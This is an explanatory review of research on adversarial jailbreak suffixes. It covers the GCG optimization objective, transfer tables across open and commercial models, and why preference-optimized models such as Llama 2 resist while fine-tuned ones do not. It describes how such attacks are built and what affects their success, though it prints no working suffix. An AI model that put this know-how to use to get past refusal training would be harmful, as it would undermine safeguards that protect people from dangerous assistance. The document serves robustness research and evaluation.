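# Why Jailbreak Suffixes Transfer Poorly to Newer and Differently Aligned Language Models

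## Adversarial suffixes and the transfer rates first reported in 2023

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, usually nonsense, that a user adds to the end of a request to get a language model to answer something it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like weapons and fraud, and an input that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that people write by hand, but suffixes come from an automated search. The best-known search needs a model's internal weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their commercial chatbots. An attacker who uses it must therefore find a suffix on a freely downloadable model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial one.

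Published transfer rates vary widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that suffixes from small open models got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer 86.6% of a set of harmful requests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that strings from a small open model succeeded against GPT-5 less than 2% of the time. The 2026 study ran a related but different test, planting instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent reads while it works and checking whether the agent carried them out. Because the two figures differ in target, source, task and measure of success, the gap between them is hard to interpret. The date of the test cannot account for the gap either, since *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the 2023 attack method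 succeeded 98.33% of the time on GPT-3.5, 12.67% on the later GPT-4o and 1.33% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all in one evaluation.

### What the search minimizes

Zou and colleagues named their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GCG looks for a suffix that makes one particular beginning of the answer likely, namely an agreement that repeats the request: "Sure, here is", followed by whatever the user asked for. Let $x$ stand for the whole input, including the request and the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of that opening. The quantity to make small is the loss

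$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to open its answer this way, and it grows as the opening becomes less probable.

Zou and colleagues chose the suffix to make the model begin its answer in a particular way, and left the rest of the answer free. They reasoned that targeting a specific harmful text would be too narrow, since many different answers would count as compliance, and would tie the suffix to a single request. They relied on an observation from earlier jailbreaks that a model that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. They also found it important that the opening repeat the request. If the target were just the word "Sure", the search could produce a suffix that instructs the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

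A suffix that works for one request on one model is of limited use, so the full objective adds up the loss over many requests and several source models, the models on which the search runs:

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{m \in M} \; \sum_{j=1}^{25} \mathcal{L}_m(r_j + s).$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $r_j + s$ is the $j$-th of 25 harmful requests with the suffix attached, and $M$ is the set of source models. The search uses the models' gradients to pick promising token swaps in the suffix, then keeps the one that lowers the total most.

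This objective has two gaps. First, it covers only the first few words of an answer. A response that starts with "Sure, here is" and then changes the subject or says nothing useful still has a low loss, so someone has to decide separately whether it counts as harmful. Second, the sum contains no term for the target model, the one on which the attacker will finally try the suffix. Transfer is a by-product of success on the source models, and that success can improve without improving transfer. In a run with four source models, Zou and colleagues found that the success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of the search, as the loss fell steeply, and then declined as the loss flattened out. They interpreted the decline as possible overfitting to the source models.

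### Why a suffix might work on another model

Researchers expected adversarial suffixes to transfer between models because of a decade of work on image classifiers. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of those made for one network also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights. The same was true of networks trained on a separate set of images, so the effect could not be a quirk of one network or data set.

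One explanation for transfer lies in the training data. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), data contain patterns that help a classifier predict the right label but that a tiny change to the input can disrupt. Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably both learn such patterns, and an input that exploits them in one will then exploit them in the other. This explanation extends naturally to suffixes because language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Zou and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why their suffixes worked on chatbots from companies with quite different methods.

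*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gave direct evidence of transfer in text as well, using a gradient-guided search that was the forerunner of GCG. A string found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also made the 345-million version produce racist text. In another experiment, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers searched for single words using two models and then tested the words on a third. On examples where the second sentence did follow, each of the five best words reduced the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to about 1% or lower.

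Transfer was uneven even then. For questions beginning with "who", Wallace and colleagues built a string that made a reading-comprehension model give a fixed false answer 48.3% of the time. The same string worked 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% of the time on three other models.

The argument from shared data may also have limited reach, because it predicts only that models will share weaknesses they acquire from similar data. Refusal comes largely from a later stage of training, which each company carries out in its own way with its own examples, so two models may not refuse through the same internal mechanism. If they do, the same suffix can act on that mechanism in both. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In its regressions, the best predictor of transfer was how strongly a suffix pushes a model's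 internal state away from refusal.

### Universality, transfer and success rates

The title of the 2023 paper uses both "universal" and "transferable", which are easily confused. A universal suffix works across many different requests, while a transferable suffix works on a model that was not used to optimize it. The distinction goes back to image research. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defined a universal perturbation as a single small change that alters a classifier's label for most images, and tested transfer to other classifiers in a separate experiment. A perturbation computed for CaffeNet changed 93.3% of that network's labels but 39.9% of VGG-16's, while one computed for VGG-16 changed 55.8% of CaffeNet's. A transfer rate therefore depends on both the source and the target model, which a single number for "transferability" does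 not show.

Suffixes can be highly universal, working on many different requests to one model, without transferring to another model. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and it worked on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used. But when Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) optimized suffixes on the same model in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the suffixes failed to transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version.

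The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases, or another model. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to comply, and allowed for human judgment. Meade and colleagues describe the measure behind the 2023 rates as string-based, meaning that it counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

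An ASR on its own can mislead, because some models answer harmful requests with no suffix at all. On Pythia-12B, an open model, a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" already succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the GCG suffix could do no more than match it. Meade and colleagues therefore report the difference that the suffix makes:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\; \text{ASR with suffix} - \text{ASR without suffix}).$$

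If a model answers 8% of harmful requests without a suffix and 34.5% with one, the ΔASR is 26.5 points. Negative values are set to zero, so a suffix that makes a model answer *fewer* harmful requests gets the same score as one with no effect. An average over several suffixes can therefore slightly overstate their effect but never understate it.

### The 2023 transfer table

For their transfer experiment, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions. They optimized suffixes on 25 of its requests and tested them on 388 others. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of two open models as sources. These were Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and Guanaco, another fine-tuned model. Two searches with different random starting points ran on the Vicuna models alone and produced two suffixes. A third search ran on all four models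 and produced one more.

The targets were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 (in its lighter "Instant" version) and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. These are the ASRs, in percent, that Zou and colleagues reported over the 388 requests:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
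| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Pooled: any of the four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The well-known figures, in the bottom row, are pooled scores. The team tried the three short suffixes and the long combined one on each request, and counted the request as answered if any of the four succeeded. No single short suffix got past 47.4% on any of these targets. PaLM-2's answers varied from one try to the next, so the team drew eight for each input and accepted any success, which gave the attack up to 32 chances per request in the pooled score.

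The bottom row is higher than the top row by 84.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 38.9 for GPT-4. Both gains somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because the request alone got one try on these models and the suffixes got four. The gain is smaller in the fairer comparison on GPT-4, where the suffix from all four source models reached 29.1% and the simple instruction to begin with "Sure, here's", which needs no search, reached 13.1%.

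The choice of source models seems to affect transfer, but not consistently. When Guanaco was added, the transfer rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. This is weak evidence because each set of source models had only one or two runs of the search, and a different random start might have produced a rather different suffix.

Claude 2, one of the five commercial targets, resisted almost completely in the study that made suffix transfer famous. Its pooled score of 2.1% comes to 8 requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues do show Claude 2 producing harmful text, but in that example they first drew the model into a word game that substituted harmless terms for the key words of the request, then applied the suffix. They also noticed what looked like a content filter in Claude's chat interface, absent from the version for programmers, and thought it might lower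 the attack's success. Since the 2023 rates already ranged from 2.1% to 86.6% depending on the target, the later literature does not show a shift from uniform success to uniform failure.

The 2023 figures vary within the paper. Zou and colleagues give 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in the running text, but "up to 84%" for the two models in the introduction. The difference between the running text and the table is trivial for GPT-3.5, but the GPT-4 rate is above half in the text and below half in the table. The table is the better baseline because it lists each rate with the suffixes that produced it and the rate without a suffix.

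### What can move a transfer rate

The target's refusal training is the first factor to examine. When Meade and colleagues followed the 2023 procedure, they got similar figures for Vicuna, the smaller Guanaco and another open model, MPT-7B-Chat. When they tested models trained for safety on human preferences between answers, suffixes from the same sets of source models added almost nothing. They attributed their different conclusion to this wider range of targets.

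The suffixes may have transferred well in 2023 partly because the source and target models were related. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues warned that this might have contributed to their high rate on GPT-3.5. The table's results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also come from dated snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, and later models sold under the same names may behave differently.

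Transfer rates also depend on how they are measured. A judge that looks for refusal phrases and one that checks for harmful content can disagree about the same response. The choice of suffixes and the rule for combining several tries can matter just as much. On GPT-3.5, these two choices alone account for the difference between success rates of 47.4% and 86.6% on the same requests.

Safeguards that a company adds after release are the hardest factor to observe from outside. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication and wrote on the project's website that some of the exact strings would probably stop working eventually. A company might have blocked those strings, placed a filter in front of the model, or trained the model further. An outsider who sees a refusal cannot easily tell which of these caused it, and Meade and colleagues gave this uncertainty as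 a reason for basing their conclusions on open models.

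## How the target model was aligned: preference optimization against fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, using examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, or both. Jailbreak suffixes transfer well to several open models whose developers used only examples, and hardly at all to some whose developers also used comparisons. It is less clear how much of this difference the training method explains.

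### Examples and comparisons

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal. If $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of the example response to a request $x$, the training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

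GCG minimizes the same kind of sum as fine-tuning, but it changes the input instead of the weights, and it does so to make an agreement likely rather than a refusal.

Preference optimization starts from pairs of responses to the same request, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, which people or another model have ranked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The language model then writes answers of its own, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and works on the pairs themselves, by reducing

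$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response, or lowers that of the worse one, relative to $p_{\text{ref}}$.

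Fine-tuning and preference optimization can both produce a model that refuses harmful requests, but preference optimization may make the model more resistant to suffixes. Fine-tuning data contain only the answer to give, while preference data also contain an answer to avoid. For a harmful request, the answer to avoid will often be a compliant one, which is what a suffix is meant to elicit. Greater resistance is not guaranteed, however, because neither kind of data normally contains suffixes. Developers usually run preference optimization after a round of fine-tuning, so the comparison is usually between models that had both and models that had only fine-tuning.

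### Transfer to thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the 2023 transfer claim on a wider set of open models. "Universal" in the title refers to transfer between models, not between requests. The 2025 journal version added more attacks and another training experiment.

Six of the 13 models had safety training by RLHF or DPO: Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7B and 13B), Google's Gemma (2B and 7B), and Starling-7B (α and β). The other seven were Vicuna and Guanaco, each in two sizes, along with Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B. The team searched for suffixes on three sets of models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. They ran the search three times on each set.

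The requests were 25 items from a curated part of AdvBench. The full benchmark is repetitive. For example, 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb". The team optimized and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, which should favor the attack. They used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, as the judge. Each search had a limit of 24 hours. Searches across the study averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023.

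The mean ΔASR was close to zero on all six preference-optimized models for every set of sources, and the preprint reports zero for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Starling-β. Among the other models, two of the three source sets produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. The suffixes largely failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety, so fine-tuning alone does not ensure that suffixes will transfer to a model.

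The longer searches could have hurt transfer, since Zou and colleagues had seen success on commercial models fall in the second half of a search. So Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment as it was first run. They drew 25 requests at random from AdvBench, ran three 500-step searches on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, and tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. They scored the answers with the string-matching judge and kept the best of the three suffixes for each target.

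The results on the older models matched the earlier findings, but MPT-7B-Chat was the only real test of transfer among them, since the suffixes were optimized on the Vicuna and Guanaco models. No suffixes transferred to Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper has no transfer result.

With the same requests and judge, the same suffixes had a high success rate on MPT-7B-Chat but never succeeded on Llama 2 7B. This supports the team's view that their conclusion differs because they tested a wider range of models, not because of their setup or metric. The replication supports this only for Llama 2 7B, since it did not include Gemma or Starling.

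The pattern also held for two attacks that work differently from GCG. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time, without gradients, and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. AutoDAN starts from readable jailbreak text and uses a genetic algorithm to mutate its sentences and paragraphs. Meade and colleagues optimized both attacks on the Vicuna models and again found that they transferred unevenly overall and very poorly to the preference-optimized models.

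The BEAST result is weak evidence because the attack did not work well even on its source model, Vicuna-7B. It succeeded on 33.3% of the requests used in the search, while its developers had reported 95.0%. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna-7B was also lower than reported, at 46.67% compared with 97.69%, but its prompts succeeded 97.33% of the time on Guanaco-7B and never on Llama 2 7B. AutoDAN's developers had reported only 6.35% on Llama 2.

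### Suffixes from preference-optimized sources

A search on Vicuna can stop at a string that is strong enough for Vicuna but too weak for Llama 2. Suffixes from a more resistant source might do better. To test this, Meade and colleagues generated three suffixes from each of nine sets of source models, which were the six preference-optimized models individually and the two members of each family together. None of the sets gave consistent transfer. Transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 failed in both directions, although they come from the same company and training program.

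Many of these suffixes hardly worked on the model they came from. On Llama 2 13B, the mean ΔASR was 4.0 points. Two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers to the 25 requests, so the third must have gained 12 points, or three requests. When the search ran on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three suffixes again got no harmful answers from either model. A suffix that fails on its source model is unlikely to work on another, so the failure from 13B to 7B is stronger evidence of GCG's weakness on these models than of poor transfer.

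Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran a later, cleaner test in *AnchorRep*, which proposes a defense against transferred suffixes. As a baseline, they first attacked models without the defense. They optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests on each source model, then tried the suffixes on the other models. The suffixes from Llama 2 7B succeeded on 23% of the requests on Llama 2 itself, but on only 1% on its successor, Llama 3 8B.

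The same suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded 34% of the time on the open model Mistral-7B, while suffixes from Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. No other source model got above 1% on Llama 2, or above 4% on Gemma-7B, while rates on Mistral ranged from 19% to 38%. The choice of target therefore seems to matter much more here than the choice of source. However, the rates have no baseline for how often each target answers without a suffix, and Mistral would probably have answered some of these requests anyway.

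Meade and colleagues use "unreliable" to mean that most GCG runs fail to find a good suffix, and "inconsistent transfer" to mean that suffixes from a given set of sources do not work on a majority of other models. They do not rule out suffixes that transfer to preference-optimized models.

### How resistant is Llama 2?

Llama 2 is the main example of a resistant model in this literature, but estimates of GCG's success rate when the search runs directly on it differ by a factor of about 20. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides another set of figures. It introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models.

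| Study | Llama 2 version | Suffix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 7B | One for all requests | 88% on requests used in the search, 84% on new ones |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 7B | One per request | 32.5% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 7B | One for several requests | 21.2% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 13B | One per request | 30.0% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 13B | One for several requests | 11.3% |
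| Meade and colleagues | 13B | One for all 25 requests, mean of three runs | ΔASR of 4.0 |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | 7B | One per request | 23% |

These numbers are not directly comparable, partly because the requests differ. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests are for copyrighted text, and the attack counts as a success only if the model reproduces it. On Llama 2 7B, the attack with one suffix per request succeeded on 3.0% of the copyright requests, 34.5% of the ordinary requests modeled on AdvBench, and 58.0% of those that came with background material. The overall figure of 32.5% averages all three types, so 34.5% is the better one to compare with the AdvBench results.

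An attack's success also depends on how many requests one suffix has to work on. A suffix for a single request should be easier to find, and in HarmBench the single-request attack did better on both sizes of Llama 2. This makes the 2023 result harder to explain, since Zou and colleagues got 84% with one suffix for all requests.

Averaging over runs may explain part of the gap. The three searches on Llama 2 13B gave gains of 0, 0 and 12 points, so the gain from one good run can be far above the mean of several. The studies also used different judges.

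Two other differences matter less. Using ΔASR instead of ASR barely changes the results for Llama 2, which answers almost no harmful requests without a suffix. Model size made little difference in HarmBench when each request had its own suffix. The attack success rate was 37.5% for Llama 2 70B, slightly higher than for the two smaller versions. Size may matter somewhat when many requests share a suffix, since the rate then fell from 21.2% at 7B to 11.3% at 13B and 10.8% at 70B.

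The closest figure to the ΔASR of 4.0 is HarmBench's 8.7% for 13B with a shared suffix on ordinary requests. On a test of 25 requests, the two differ by about one request. The studies from 2024 onwards therefore roughly agree that GCG has limited success on Llama 2, even with full access to its weights. The 2023 figure is much higher, and no study has isolated the reason.

### Models that learned to refuse but not to resist

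If the type of training matters, a fine-tuned model should be easy to attack even when it refuses ordinary harmful requests as well as Llama 2 does. Meade and colleagues tested this with several fine-tuned models. They trained some of these themselves from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had not yet trained to chat or refuse requests.

DistilLlama2-7B was the most informative of these. The team had Llama 2 7B Chat write new answers for conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, and fine-tuned the base model on those answers. Saferpaca-7B was fine-tuned on a general instruction data set with 2,000 safety instructions added, and SelfAlign-7B was fine-tuned on examples that a base model generated under a small set of written guidelines. Vicuna and Koala, which other groups had trained, imitate larger chatbots.

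The preprint gives the percentage of harmful answers, without any suffix, averaged over five sets of requests:

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimization | 0.00% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on Llama 2 Chat's answers | 0.20% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.02% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning with added safety examples | 2.10% |
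| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on examples from a base model | 4.81% |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on a larger chatbot's answers | 12.02% |
| Koala-7B | Fine-tuning on larger chatbots' answers | 20.41% |

On these tests DistilLlama2 is practically as safe as the model it imitates, and safer than Starling-β, but it is more vulnerable to a suffix search. After 100 steps of GCG, the fine-tuned models (DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna) all had a ΔASR of at least 40 points, while the preference-optimized models (Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-β) were still at zero. An increase of 40 points means harmful answers to ten more of the 25 requests than without the suffix.

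DistilLlama2 and Llama 2 Chat started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining cannot explain why Llama 2 Chat is more resistant to jailbreak suffixes. The two models also refuse ordinary harmful requests about equally often, so refusing those requests is not enough to make a model resistant. The resistance must come from something in Meta's later training that a model does not pick up by learning to copy Llama 2 Chat's answers. RLHF is an obvious candidate, but Meta also put Llama 2 through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people tried to break the model and the developers trained it on the results. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

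Suffixes also transferred more easily to fine-tuned models. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from 21 sets of source models and recorded the result from the most effective set for each target. Koala and Saferpaca showed a good deal of transfer, while Llama 2 7B and Starling-β showed almost none, even though choosing the best source afterwards inflates the rates. The team considers a ΔASR of about 20 points substantial for a transferred suffix, because most suffixes gain no more than about 50 points even on their own source.

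The suffixes that worked on fine-tuned models were largely universal. For the four fine-tuned models that the team examined most closely, the gain was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not covered, but their effect was smaller on a set drawn from Anthropic's red-teaming data. These tests may overstate how general the suffixes are, because all the requests were similar in length and many were similar in style.

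### The controlled experiment with DPO

Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling differ from the fine-tuned models in much more than the use of preference data, since their developers had different budgets, data and testing programs. Isolating the effect of the training method requires training the same model on the same data twice, once with preference optimization and once with fine-tuning. The journal version of the study reports such an experiment.

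Meade and colleagues started from Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small model that other researchers had pruned from a larger one. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning and another by DPO, both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of human preferences. GCG succeeded on the DPO copy as quickly as on the fine-tuned models, and the mean ΔASR was similar for the two copies. This suggests that preference optimization does not by itself make a model harder to attack.

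The team suggests that the model may have been too small, or had too little training data, for DPO to work properly. This is plausible, since 1.3 billion parameters is small and one data set is much less than a company would use. But they did not test this explanation by repeating the experiment with a larger model or more data. They also acknowledge that factors such as data and scale may matter alongside the method.

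This result considerably weakens the causal claim. The study's only experiment that varied the training method while holding the model and data constant found no effect. The large differences appear in comparisons between finished models, where the training method is confounded with everything else a well-funded safety program involves. These comparisons support the narrower claim that some preference-optimized models resist suffixes much better than fine-tuned models that refuse about as often, but they do not show that switching from fine-tuning to DPO will produce the same resistance.

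### Differences between model families

In the larger HarmBench study, Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six families and found no correlation between size and resistance, but large differences between families. With one suffix per request, the success rates over all HarmBench requests were 65.5% and 67.0% for the two sizes of Vicuna, 61.5% and 62.3% for Baichuan 2, and 59.2% and 62.9% for two sizes of Qwen. The rates for the three Llama 2 models were between 30.0% and 37.5%. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

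The gap between the Vicuna and Llama 2 families is especially useful because the version of Vicuna in HarmBench is a fine-tuned Llama 2. As with DistilLlama2, models that started from the same pretrained weights differed greatly in resistance after different later training.

The individual families, however, do not show a clean division between preference-optimized and fine-tuned models. The next table gives HarmBench's results for its ordinary requests, along with the safety training as Mazeika and colleagues describe it.

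| Model | Training relevant to safety | Request alone | Suffix optimized on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety training with repeated red teaming | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Filtered pretraining data, red teaming, reinforcement learning with a harmlessness reward | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Starling 7B | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Fine-tuning and DPO, for helpfulness only | 83.0% | 90.5% |
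| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning on a larger chatbot's answers | 21.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 7B | No specific safety measures | 46.0% | 88.0% |

Training a model with DPO does not by itself make it safe. Zephyr's developers used DPO to make the model more helpful, and it answered 83.0% of harmful requests with no attack. Meade and colleagues' definition of alignment by preference optimization excludes such a model, because it counts only preference training for safety.

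Baichuan 2 is a more serious counterexample. It was trained for harmlessness by reinforcement learning, and its safety training included the elements usually credited for Llama 2's resistance, yet a direct attack succeeded 80.5% of the time. HarmBench's transfer version of GCG also raised the success rate from 14.0% for the request alone to 64.0% on the 7B model, and from 12.5% to 58.6% on the 13B model.

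Even this figure varies between studies. Wertheizer and colleagues found that no source model's suffixes succeeded more than 10% of the time on a converted copy of Baichuan 2, and that the copy's own suffixes never worked. Differences in the judge, the prompt format or the conversion could explain the discrepancy.

The results for Starling are even harder to reconcile. The finding that suffixes fail on preference-optimized models is based on three model families, including Starling, and in that study Starling-β gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests without a suffix. In HarmBench, Starling gave harmful answers to 65.0% of requests without a suffix and 75.0% with a transferred one. Wertheizer and colleagues also found Starling easy to attack, with success rates of 34% to 78% for suffixes from other models.

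The system message, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request, probably contributed to Starling's resistance. Meade and colleagues ran Starling with the message Meta wrote for Llama 2, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. They used the same message with OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling's developers started from, and suffixes transferred poorly to both. Since OpenChat had no preference training for safety, Starling's resistance in this study may come more from the system message, or from something it inherited from OpenChat, than from RLHF.

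The system message cannot explain the whole pattern. Gemma resisted without one, and DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign were all easy to attack even though the team trained them with Llama 2's system message. But the system message weakens the evidence from Starling. The evidence linking preference optimization to resistance therefore comes mainly from Llama 2 and Gemma, two families from large companies with extensive safety programs.

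### Llama 3 and GPT-3.5

In more recent baseline tests, reported in *AnchorRep*, suffixes that Wertheizer and colleagues optimized directly on each model succeeded on 5% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 77% for Mistral-7B. Suffixes from all 20 source models, about 2,000 in total, succeeded 2.5% of the time on Llama 3 and 36.6% on Mistral. The team attributes Llama 3's resistance to Meta's RLHF.

The contrast between Llama 3 and Mistral is real, but it does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Mistral's developers took no specific safety measures, so the comparison pits a model with a full safety program against one with very little safety training of any kind. The fine-tuned Vicuna-7B would be a better comparison, and it scored 5% in the same tests, the same as Llama 3. HarmBench's direct attack on Vicuna-7B had succeeded 90.0% of the time on ordinary requests.

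A gap of that size suggests that Wertheizer and colleagues ran a weaker attack or judged its results more strictly. If so, we can infer less about the model from a low score. Their own figures also vary. A matrix of attacks between 19 models, scored by the same automated judge, gives 1% for Llama 3, 17% for Vicuna and 69% for Mistral. Llama 3 is at or near the bottom in both sets of figures, but it scores clearly below Vicuna only in the matrix.

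A model that resists suffixes can still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Wertheizer and colleagues tested the same undefended Llama 3 with TAP, in which another language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary language. TAP succeeded 50% of the time, ten times as often as GCG.

GPT-3.5 does not fit this division. OpenAI trained it with human feedback, and Meade and colleagues class it as preference-optimized, yet they reproduced the transfer that Zou and colleagues reported. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Unknown filters or patches may have affected both results. If the transfer to GPT-3.5 is real, preference optimization did not prevent it, and the reason may be that Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

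## Distillation and shared representations as causes of transfer

GPT-3.5 is the best-known model that transferred suffixes have broken, but it may have been a special case because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. In this kind of training, called distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers. The student may also pick up some of the teacher's weaknesses, so a suffix that an attacker finds on the student could work on the teacher.

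Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation might partly explain why their suffixes worked more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and hardly ever on Claude 2. They noted that Vicuna is "in some sense a distilled version" of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers had already established that attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. GPT-3.5 may have done so badly partly because the attackers had Vicuna, which was close to a copy of it. Zou and colleagues therefore cautioned that the results "may be somewhat misleading" as evidence that newer models are harder to attack. They proposed testing this by distilling similar students from Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rate on those models improved.

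### Testing the hypothesis on the 2023 results

If suffixes transfer because Vicuna was trained to imitate GPT-3.5, success rates should be high on GPT-3.5 and low on other companies' models. The pooled rates for GPT-3.5 (86.6%) and Claude 2 (2.1%) fit this prediction, but those for Google's PaLM-2 (66.0%) and Anthropic's Claude 1 (47.9%) do not. Both are higher than the rate for GPT-4 (46.9%), which comes from the same company as GPT-3.5.

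But the pooled scores are a poor test because they include a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized partly on Guanaco. The two suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone are more informative, and GPT-3.5 has almost no lead with them. The better one raised the success rate over that of the request alone by 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 26.5 on GPT-4 and 31.7 on PaLM-2.

Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 only with the other suffixes, reaching 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco and 79.6% with all three suffixes joined into one. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones. Zou and colleagues attribute this to its length, because GPT-4 more often failed to parse the input and returned requests for clarification. Some of the gap between the two OpenAI models therefore reflects how they handle a long string of nonsense, which has no obvious connection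 to Vicuna's training.

PaLM-2 may be less of an exception than its 31.7% success rate for these suffixes suggests, because that rate counts a request as answered if any of eight tries succeeded. The rate for a single try could be anywhere from about 4%, if each of those requests succeeded on only one of its eight tries, to 31.7%, if PaLM-2 responded the same way on all eight. The published figures do not show where in this range it lies.

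Suffixes from Vicuna alone hardly ever worked on Claude 1, which fits the hypothesis. But the success rate jumped to 37.6% with the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco, and similarity to ChatGPT cannot explain why adding Guanaco helped so much on an Anthropic model. It also cannot explain why the same suffix almost never worked on Claude 2, unless Claude 1 was much closer to the source models than Claude 2 was. A change in Anthropic's safety training seems at least as likely an explanation.

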